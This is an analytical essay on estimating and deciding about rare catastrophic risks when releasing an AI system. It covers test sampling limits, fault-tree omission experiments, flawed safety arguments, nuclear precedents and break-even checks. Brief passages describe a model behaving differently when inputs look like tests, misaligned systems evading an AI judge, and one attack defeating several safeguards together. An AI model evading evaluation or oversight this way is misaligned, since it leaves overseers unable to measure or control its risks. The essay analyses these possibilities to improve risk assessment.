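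Some estimators put the probability of failure at exactly zero when their search finds no failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their own method was usually better than the strongest alternative when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. They conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on which error is worse.

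A release decision based on expected utility should use the average of the plausible probabilities. Suppose a company's best estimate is that full release adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe, but a figure ten times lower and one ten times higher seem equally plausible. The average of 0.04, 0.4 and 4 is 1.48 percentage points, which raises the expected loss from $400 million to $1.48 billion. In this example, uncertainty by a factor of ten in either direction therefore strengthens the case for staged release.

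### What the tests cannot detect

All these methods rely on a person or program to recognise a failure. Angell and colleagues, like many researchers, use another language model as the judge and acknowledge that it makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a true failure rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times too high. If it misses most real failures, the estimate will be too low, and taking more samples will not correct it.

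The 3/n limit also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a system passes a million tests, but the tests omit a new use that will make up 1% of its ten billion uses after release. If one in 1,000 of those new uses fails, there will be 100,000 failures, more than three times the upper limit of 30,000 calculated from the tests. Jones and colleagues do not study such differences between test and deployment queries, but they note that adversaries may adapt to the model and that people may put a more capable system to new uses. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when test and real inputs are almost identical by common statistical measures, their highest risk scores can differ enormously if the deployment is large enough.

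A limited release reduces this problem because its users supply real inputs. If the first stage covered 1% of the ten billion uses and no failure occurred, the upper limit for all ten billion would fall from 30,000 failures to 300. The lower limit holds only if the company would have noticed a failure and if the first users resemble the later ones. Customers who sign up for a limited trial may be more careful than the public, and attackers may wait for the full release.

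Running more tests doesn't help if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 real uses but never on anything resembling an evaluation. After a million clean tests, evaluators would estimate at most 30,000 failures in ten billion uses, when there would actually be about 10 million. Importance sampling on the same test prompts would not correct the error, because it estimates how the original model responds to those prompts. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also cause harm in ways the judge fails to detect.

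Finally, the probability of a catastrophe depends on both how often a system fails and how likely each failure is to lead to one. If a system produces 100 dangerous responses in ten billion uses, and each independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to the $100 billion catastrophe, the total chance is about 0.5%. Testing the model helps to estimate the number of dangerous responses. The chance that one leads to catastrophe depends on who receives it, what else they have and whether other defences stop them. A tenfold error in either estimate has the same effect on the expected loss.

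The damage may also depend on timing, as when a shared fault halts thousands of payment systems on the same day. Some disasters might involve no faulty response. If thousands of companies used the same model to manage their investments, it could give each of them sensible advice to sell on the same day and cause a crash. A test that judged the responses one at a time would find no failures.

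## Why are catastrophes left out, and can very small estimates be trusted?

Tests and decision tables cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and people tend to overestimate how complete their lists are. Companies may also have little financial reason to look for the dangers they have missed. When an analyst does include a catastrophe and calculates a tiny probability for it, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be much larger than the probability itself.

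### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each main type of cause. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a complicated system will fail. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Two more groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches. The researchers told all three groups that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

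*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that most of the missing branches' share went to the remaining named branches. A student who noticed the gaps would have moved that share to "all other problems". The last column of the table shows how much of it went to that category.

| Group | Missing branches | Correct share for "other" | Actual share for "other" | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
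|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

"Correct" here means matching the answers of people who saw the full tree. Nobody compared the answers with repair records, so the experiment shows that the estimates depended on the diagram, but it doesn't show which diagram led to more accurate estimates.

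The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. They did a little better than that description suggests, since they moved 41% of the missing share and students with the same tree moved only 16%. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics missed more than half of the share.

In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. This error is more serious for a release decision, because a board with a short list of dangers may underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge how much each one contributes. The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978; reprinted 2012), also found that splitting one branch into two made that type of cause seem more important.

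Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the reasons psychologists have proposed for why people miss gaps in a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count an ignition fault under "battery" when they see no ignition branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was and separately observed which causes people could think of. A company would need different remedies for these mistakes. Brainstorming may help a safety team that has forgotten a cause, but it will not help if the board never questions the team's list.

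### Listing cases raises the estimate

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Let s(H) be the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description H, and s(A) the strength for its alternative. Then

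judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Listing the cases that a description covers usually increases its support. Suppose "the release causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has 99, so the judged probability of a catastrophe is 1%. If the analyst instead writes "the release causes a cyberattack, a pandemic or a financial crash", each case might have a support of 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The judged probability then rises to about 1.8%, although the analyst has learned nothing.

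*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found this effect in doctors. The researchers described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The others had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, but doctors with the long list gave "none of the above" and the three added diagnoses a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and doctors gave it 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

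Reminding doctors of a disease they had forgotten could explain this result, but not that of a second experiment, in which 52 expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. Nobody could have forgotten that these outcomes exist, yet the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students only about surviving or dying in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%. People therefore seem to overestimate the chance of an outcome when its alternatives are unspecified, and not simply because they are asked about it.

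The wording also affected treatment. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

A longer list of possibilities doesn't necessarily make estimates more accurate. All four groups of physicians in the heart attack experiment gave higher figures than the medical literature supported. An analyst who splits the dangers of full release into ten rows but puts those of staged release in one could make full release look worse just by listing its dangers in more detail. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

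People can also exaggerate a rare danger once they have a vivid picture of it. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated yearly deaths in the United States from 41 causes. They typically estimated 564 deaths from tornadoes, when the true figure was about 99, and 1,476 from diabetes, when the true figure was about 39,000. The catastrophes most likely to be missing from a table may therefore be undramatic ones, such as a shared software fault.

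### Learning about rare events from experience

A manager who has overseen many releases learns about their dangers differently from someone who reads a probability in a report. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied this difference in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), using 100 students and six pairs of gambles. Half of the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others clicked buttons to sample outcomes as often as they liked, then chose one gamble to play for real money.

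In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or accept a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the description, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by sampling.

The students drew few samples, with a median of 15 for each problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In small samples, people are more likely to see a rare outcome too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% rare outcome, about 392 will see it once or never, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often. The imbalance is greater for rarer events. If each release has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, a manager who has overseen 50 independent releases has a 78% chance of never having seen one.

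Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people underweight rare events when they learn from experience, but prospect theory, the best-known account of how people actually choose, holds that they give small stated probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the students had treated the outcomes they saw normally but had seen too few rare ones. When they reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had observed, most of the choices fitted prospect theory. In their own experiment, 46 students estimated probabilities that closely matched the frequencies they had observed, with a median correlation of 0.97.

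A later review supports much of this reply, but not all. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points, in the direction expected if people underweight rare outcomes when learning from experience. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it almost vanished on the same measure when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of the trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared in the person's sample. But some of the gap remained even when the samples matched the true probabilities.

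Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability up to 20% as rare, and their rarest outcome had a 2.5% chance, so their results may not extend to one-in-a-million catastrophes. Small samples are certainly a problem for such catastrophes, though. The company's own record will probably contain none, so even a manager with a perfect memory and sound judgment has to learn about them from outside sources.

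### Owners who cannot lose the whole amount

Limited liability can also lead a company to leave a catastrophe out of its decision, even when nobody has forgotten or overlooked it. Under this legal rule, owners can lose what they have invested in a company but no more. The owners of a $10 billion company therefore count only a tenth of the running example's $100 billion loss, so they could prefer full release in the earlier calculation even though it was worse for the world.

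For the owners, the break-even probability, the added chance of catastrophe at which full release stops being the better option, is

$180 million / $10 billion = 1.8 percentage points

For everyone together, the figure is 0.18 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the overall figure falls to 0.018 percentage points, but the owners' figure stays at 1.8. Limited liability thus leaves the part of a loss above a certain size out of the owners' calculation, much as a probability threshold leaves out losses that are too unlikely.

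The rule also weakens the incentive to investigate. Suppose the company thinks full release is equally likely to add nothing or 0.8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and a study could settle which. Without the study, staged release is best for society as a whole. If the study finds no added risk, the company can switch to full release and gain $180 million, so the study is worth $90 million on average. But it is worth nothing to the owners, who would choose full release whatever it found, because even in the bad case their expected loss rises by only $80 million. An otherwise sensible company may therefore never pay to find out whether its decision table omits a catastrophic outcome.

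This calculation understates some companies' incentive to avoid the harm. Investors who own shares across the whole economy would bear part of the other $90 billion through their other holdings. Executives may also care about the harm for its own sake, or expect to suffer from it personally. But if a company disregards a catastrophe because others would bear most of the loss, training its staff to imagine more scenarios will not change its decision.

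### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a company does investigate, and its experts report a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should simply adopt that figure, because it is the probability only if the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The laws of probability then give

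P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the chance of X if A is true. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

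Making the stated risk even smaller barely lowers the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Replacing one in a billion with that number in the formula above would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

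Ord and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence on how often errors occur. Journals in one large medical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1–2% of hospital drug administrations had a dose error. Roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, and audits found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets.

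People's confidence is not a reliable guide to which arguments are sound. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong 10% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

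An argument can be wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues recommend assessing each separately. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Long calculations are also prone to error. A safety analysis for an American particle collider used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of one kind of disaster was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

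The error rates are weaker evidence than they first appear, because most rounding errors and many retractions would not turn a safe experiment into a deadly one. The relevant figure is the chance of a flaw large enough to change the conclusion. For example, the American collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw did not change the conclusion.

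The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, but admitted that nobody had much idea what the right figure was. A reasonable starting point is the probability that a careful person would have given before reading the safety argument. That probability may be very low for an invented danger with no known mechanism, and much higher for an AI system that has already shown dangerous abilities.

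For the release decision, the same formula applies to the difference in risk between the options. Suppose that, according to a safety report, full release adds one in ten million to the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe, for an expected cost of $10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the report is unsound, and full release would then add 2 percentage points, the added chance is about 0.2 percentage points. The expected cost rises to about $200 million, which reverses the recommendation. A flaw that made both kinds of release equally dangerous would not affect the choice.

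### Objections to the error argument

Doubts about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, and Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other plausible figure is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. It would lower the estimate for an event that experts call almost certain.

Another objection is that the argument forbids everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection to taking tiny risks seriously by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues' answer is more general because it also applies to tiny risks, but it fails when only one option could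 plausibly lead to disaster.

Nobody can reduce the chance of error to zero, but independent arguments can make it much smaller. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments: that tiny black holes should evaporate, that stable ones would keep their electric charge, and that stable, uncharged ones that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. Together they provide less protection if they rely on the same physics.

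Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the experts' figure of one in a billion is correct, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million. The combined probability is still about one in ten million, which is 100 times the experts' figure.

### What nuclear reactors show

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where people can compare a calculated risk of disaster with decades of experience. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used fault trees to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study in 1978, was certain that its margins of error were too narrow but added, "We cannot say by how much." The committee blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment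 of uncertainty. In 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

American reactors have since accumulated about 5,000 reactor-years of operation. At the predicted rate, the expected number of core melts over that period is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 22%. The single accident at Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence against the prediction.

The worldwide record looks worse for the prediction, which implies one core melt in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. There have been at least five in that time: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the prediction were right and core melts were independent, the probability of five or more would be 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents, and the probability of three or more is 8%. The study also did not cover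 Chernobyl's Soviet design. The record suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of about five, but it does not suggest a thousandfold error. If the estimate were one in a billion, no fleet of reactors could run long enough to reveal even a thousandfold error.

The Fukushima reactors also show how safeguards that seem independent can fail together. Suppose a reactor has five cooling systems, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all five will fail only once in ten billion emergencies. But if a single event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling them all, total failure is about a million times more likely. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. An AI developer who multiplies the failure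 rates of safety training, an output filter and a monitoring system is also wrong to assume independence if one attack can defeat all three.

A risk estimate can be wrong even when the fault tree is complete, if the probabilities are calculated incorrectly. *Can We Trust PSA?* examines the standard way of calculating probabilities in nuclear risk assessment, which reduces a tree to the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident. It compares this method with another and finds that the standard one gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

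### When an AI model does the analysis

Companies can now ask an AI model to weigh a decision, so the model's attitude to risk may affect the recommendation. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured this attitude by finding the certain payment at which a model stops choosing a gamble. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and the certain payment varied from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model, which considers only the average payoff, switches to the certain payment at about 10 tokens, and a risk-averse model switches at a lower amount.

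Newer models were generally closer to risk neutral. OpenAI's full-sized models switched at 7.57 tokens (GPT-4.1), 9.29 (GPT-5.1) and 9.49 (GPT-5.6). With payments in whole tokens, 9.49 counts as risk neutral, because the model takes the gamble over 9 tokens but not over 10. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models calculate the expected value and follow it, which would also explain why rewording the question affects their answers less.

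Anthropic's Claude Opus models were the exception. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases. Opus 5 also varied more with the wording than the other leading models Mikaelson and colleagues compared. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Larger sums made several models more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 discounted gambles by 10% when the average payout was $10 and by 24% when it was $10 million.

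Making a model more risk-averse does not make up for leaving out an outcome. With only the coarse table for the running example, full release leads by $180 million. Even a 24% discount for risk leaves a lead of about $137 million, so the model still recommends full release. If the table includes the catastrophe and full release adds 0.4 percentage points to its probability, even a risk-neutral model recommends staged release. Risk aversion matters in closer cases, such as the earlier one in which full release was slightly better on average but a cautious chooser preferred staged release.

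Mikaelson and colleagues tested only gambles with even odds and left rare, extreme losses to later work. They also told the models every possible outcome, so their results don't show whether a model would notice that one was missing. Some of their more realistic scenarios suggest that stating a consequence explicitly can make a model's choices much less sensitive to wording. When a prompt said that a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, the models made nearly the same choice however the researchers reworded it. When a bad result meant only less revenue or fewer trips, the choices shifted much more with the wording.

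## Which checks reveal an omitted catastrophe before the choice is made?

The cheapest check for an omitted catastrophe is a single division. Let D be the recommended option's decision margin and L the size of a loss that the model leaves out. The recommendation becomes wrong when that option adds more than

D / L

to the chance of the loss. In the running example, this break-even probability is the familiar 0.18 percentage points. The company can work it out without estimating how likely the catastrophe is. It then has to ask whether it can rule out that full release adds that much risk.

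Directors who disagree about the risk may still agree on the choice. If one thinks full release adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk and another thinks it adds 2, both should prefer staged release, because both estimates are above the threshold of 0.18.

### Ruling out the break-even probability

Few people can judge a 0.18% chance intuitively, so it helps to convert it into a rate of dangerous responses, which can be tested. Suppose, as before, that each dangerous response has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing the catastrophe and that the system will have ten billion uses. Full release reaches the break-even point if it produces 36 more dangerous responses than staged release, or about one more per 280 million uses. By the Rule of Three, the company would need more than 800 million tests without a failure to rule out that rate, so a million clean tests would not be enough.

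Other decisions pass the check at once. Suppose the better of two price plans is ahead by the same $180 million, and the worst loss anyone can connect with the choice is $200 million. The better plan would remain the better choice unless it raised the chance of that loss by more than 90 percentage points.

American regulators use the same calculation for benefits that they cannot express in money. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standards for economic analysis of federal rules, strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values, according to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is enthusiastic about the method, discusses a rule meant to improve drivers' view behind their cars. The Department of Transportation justified the rule partly by noting that victims include very young children, sometimes hit by their own parents. The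 standard value of $9 million for a life saved leaves out the parent's lifelong anguish. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a rule costs $300 million more than its measured benefits and prevents 50 deaths. It breaks even if the unmeasured benefits are worth $6 million per death prevented, and officials can then judge whether that is plausible.

Sunstein defends the method by arguing that people can often put a limit on a value they cannot measure. For example, the value of a life saved might be an upper limit on the value of preventing an injury. If a rule would break even only when preventing an injury is worth more than that, officials can reject the rule without knowing what an injury costs. Catastrophes are harder to limit in this way, because no established figure gives a maximum for the chance that a new AI system will cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. The break-even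 calculation gives the company the probability of disaster at which deployment stops being worthwhile, but does not help it find out whether the actual probability is higher.

A company can also apply the check to several uncertain quantities at once. *Requisite decision modelling* (1982), a case study by the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips, describes a manufacturer whose product the government might soon ban. The company could keep making it, or introduce an improved version that would escape the ban but might lose customers to rivals using microchips. The directors entered more and more pessimistic assumptions into a computer model of the next ten years until the old product came out ahead. By then no director believed all the assumptions, so they agreed on the new product even though they still disagreed about the uncertainties.

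The case shows that the method can settle an argument in a real boardroom, but the directors' agreement is weaker evidence that the method works than a good result would be. The directors could vary only what was already in their model. They also rejected one pessimistic combination of values, although other combinations might have reversed the choice. In the running example, the break-even figure is 0.18 percentage points only if full release earns an extra $200 million. If it earns an extra $120 million, the figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

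### Adding rarer losses

The division handles one catastrophe at a time. Nordhaus's method is a slower check that adds rarer and rarer events until the recommendation stops changing. The table applies this method to the running example, using additional invented losses.

| Loss added to the model | Extra chance under full release | Extra expected cost | Lead of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +$180 million |
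| $2 billion | 1 in 100 | $20 million | +$160 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 250 | $400 million | −$240 million |
| $500 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $100 million | −$340 million |
| $2 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | −$360 million |
| $10 trillion | 1 in a million | $10 million | −$370 million |

To decide when to stop adding outcomes, it is better to ask what could still reverse the recommendation than to look at how much the last addition changed the lead. The $2 billion loss reduced the lead only slightly, so an analyst who stopped there might have concluded that rare events hardly matter. After the last row, staged release is ahead by $370 million, so only a disaster that staged release makes more likely could change the choice. If staging raised the chance of such a disaster by one in ten million, the loss would have to exceed $3.7 quadrillion to reverse the choice, more than thirty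 times what the world produces in a year. Human extinction, valued earlier at roughly $80 quadrillion, exceeds that threshold. The analyst therefore still has to ask whether staging could raise the chance of extinction by more than about one in 200 million.

This check works only if the analyst looks for disasters under both options. Suppose staging leaves an older, weaker system protecting important networks for longer, which adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a $50 trillion disaster. The expected cost of staging rises by $500 million, putting full release ahead again by $130 million. The recommendation has now changed twice. If it kept changing as the analyst added rarer events, the choice would depend on the estimates for the rarest events, which are the least reliable.

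Both checks work only if someone has named the catastrophe, because a team that has never thought of it will not divide by the loss it would cause or add a row for it.

### Finding scenarios that nobody listed

The easiest way to allow for missing scenarios is to add a row for "anything else". The fault-tree experiments suggest that people will give this row too little weight if they fill it in by intuition. A company could use its own records instead. If 10 of its last 40 serious incidents had causes missing from the lists it made before release, it could assume its current list also covers only three quarters of the expected cost. If the listed incidents had an expected cost of $15 million, it would then estimate the total at $20 million.

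That correction assumes that unlisted incidents cost about as much as listed ones, so it is little help with a catastrophe larger than any on record. For such a catastrophe, the company can leave the row's value blank and calculate the average loss that would reverse the choice, so that the team knows what size of disaster to look for. If the row adds one percentage point of risk under full release, that loss is $18 billion.

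In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly. Each member privately writes down the reasons, and the team then compares the lists. The exercise lets people raise doubts without having to argue that the plan will fail. Experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989 support the idea behind it, since people gave more reasons for an outcome when told it had definitely happened. But more reasons are not necessarily better ones, and listing causes can also inflate probability estimates, as it did with the doctors' diagnoses. A company should therefore use a premortem to add rows to its table, and estimate the probabilities of those rows in a separate step.

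A structured list of hazards takes much longer. Probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents could happen, normally starts from the parts of a machine and their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a system's characteristics instead, because engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Assessors work through four groups of characteristics:

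- capabilities, such as planning
- specialised knowledge, such as how to attack computer networks
- affordances, meaning the tools, connections and surroundings that let the system act
- the areas of life where harm could occur

For each characteristic, the assessors hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this one were as strong as it could plausibly be. When asking this about connections to other software, an assessor might notice that one model could end up controlling thousands of companies' payments. The assessors also consider both harm from mistakes and harm from doing something well, such as planning a fraud. They then look for dangerous combinations of characteristics.

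Next, the assessors write a causal chain for each danger, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They estimate each step separately, for example as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 8%, their product is 0.4%. With a chain like this, an assessor can see which assumption matters most and that a safeguard which halved the chance of misuse would halve the total. The assessors record their evidence for every step. When they work as a team, they make their first estimates independently, discuss large differences, and keep the highest estimate that still seems reasonable.

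Wisakanto and colleagues assign each danger a broad band for probability and another for severity, then report the highest risk level they find. This helps identify dangers but is less useful for choosing between two plans because, as in any risk matrix, broad bands can give both plans the same rating. Keeping the highest estimates also prevents complacency but makes the result less accurate, and an average weighed against the benefits of release should not be biased in either direction. A company would do better to use this method to find the scenario and then calculate its break-even probability.

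The evidence for the method is comments from risk experts, who particularly liked the step-by-step chains and the search in both directions. Its spreadsheet tool was still in early user testing when the paper appeared. Wisakanto and colleagues do not report whether teams that use the method find more dangers than teams that do not. They warn that assessors may fixate on the categories supplied, that people struggle to distinguish between low probabilities, and that some dangers will remain unknown. A thorough assessment also takes too much time and expertise for some organisations.

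### Separating the writers from the pricers

A board needs probabilities to make much use of a list of scenarios, and it is hard to trust a probability that isn't based on a scenario. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers usually have scenarios or probabilities but not both. Published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and often stop before the harm occurs. Published estimates mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one input to a risk calculation.

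*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes combining scenario writing with risk estimation, but giving the tasks to different people. An agency (a public body, a charity or an insurer) writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency adds their estimates to those for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result, and starts on another story.

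The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and insurers have to estimate their losses given the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. This precedent supports only part of the proposal, because insurers mainly estimate losses. The AI version would also need a probability, which is harder to estimate for an event that has never happened.

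Because the underwriters judge how likely each story is, the writers can be as alarming as they like while the underwriters remain sceptical. In one invented story, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. The underwriters could call this very unlikely. They would also have to decide how much of the detail matters, since an attack on another city's subway would be just as bad. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail an underwriter needs.

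The preferred stories have a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the loss. In the subway story, a company could watch for requests to design poisons and alert the authorities. Identifying the turning point may be more useful to an AI developer than the probability, because it can add an option to the table, such as full release with that monitoring.

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to estimate what people miss if they never write such stories. Suppose the stories describe dangers with a combined yearly chance λ and an average loss ξ, and an analyst who does not use the process would have thought of a share π of them anyway. Her estimate of the yearly loss is too low by

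(1 − π) × λ × ξ

With a chance of 0.5%, a loss of $100 billion and a share of one fifth, the gap is $400 million a year. But the formula compares her estimate with the underwriters' estimate, not with the true risk. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, so it is not evidence that their figures would be accurate. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as frightened as the writers. A single exaggerated story could then lead a regulator to ban a system, especially early on, when few other stories balance it.

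They have not tried the process on AI and suggest that using it is the best way to find out whether it works. Writers may choose dramatic disasters or ones that resemble past events. Finishing a long list of stories could also make an analyst overconfident that little is missing, whereas someone who had never tried might assume that the unknown risk was large. One reason to keep some of the stories private is that published ones might teach attackers something. Another is that a misaligned AI system could choose a harmful action that none of the published stories described.

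### Deciding whether to keep modelling

Each of these checks takes time, and none can prove that a model is complete. Phillips's *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) gives a rule for when to stop. A model is requisite when its form and content are sufficient to solve the problem. The people responsible for the decision build it with a specialist, and whenever the results make them uneasy, they look for the reason and improve the model. They stop when changing the assumptions no longer gives them new insights.

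This rule makes vague discomfort useful, because a director who dislikes the recommendation for full release but cannot explain why may have half-noticed the missing catastrophe. However, a group that shares a blind spot will also run out of new insights, perhaps quickly. Phillips recommends including people with different views, using adversarial argument, and having a neutral specialist.

Poh and Horvitz (1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, replace unease with a calculation. Before doing more work on a model, an analyst estimates what the work might reveal. Let μ be an option's expected utility after the extra work. The value of refinement is then

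E[highest μ among the options] − highest E[μ] among the options

where E is the average over everything the work might reveal. As with option value, this is never negative before costs, and it is zero if no possible finding would change the choice.

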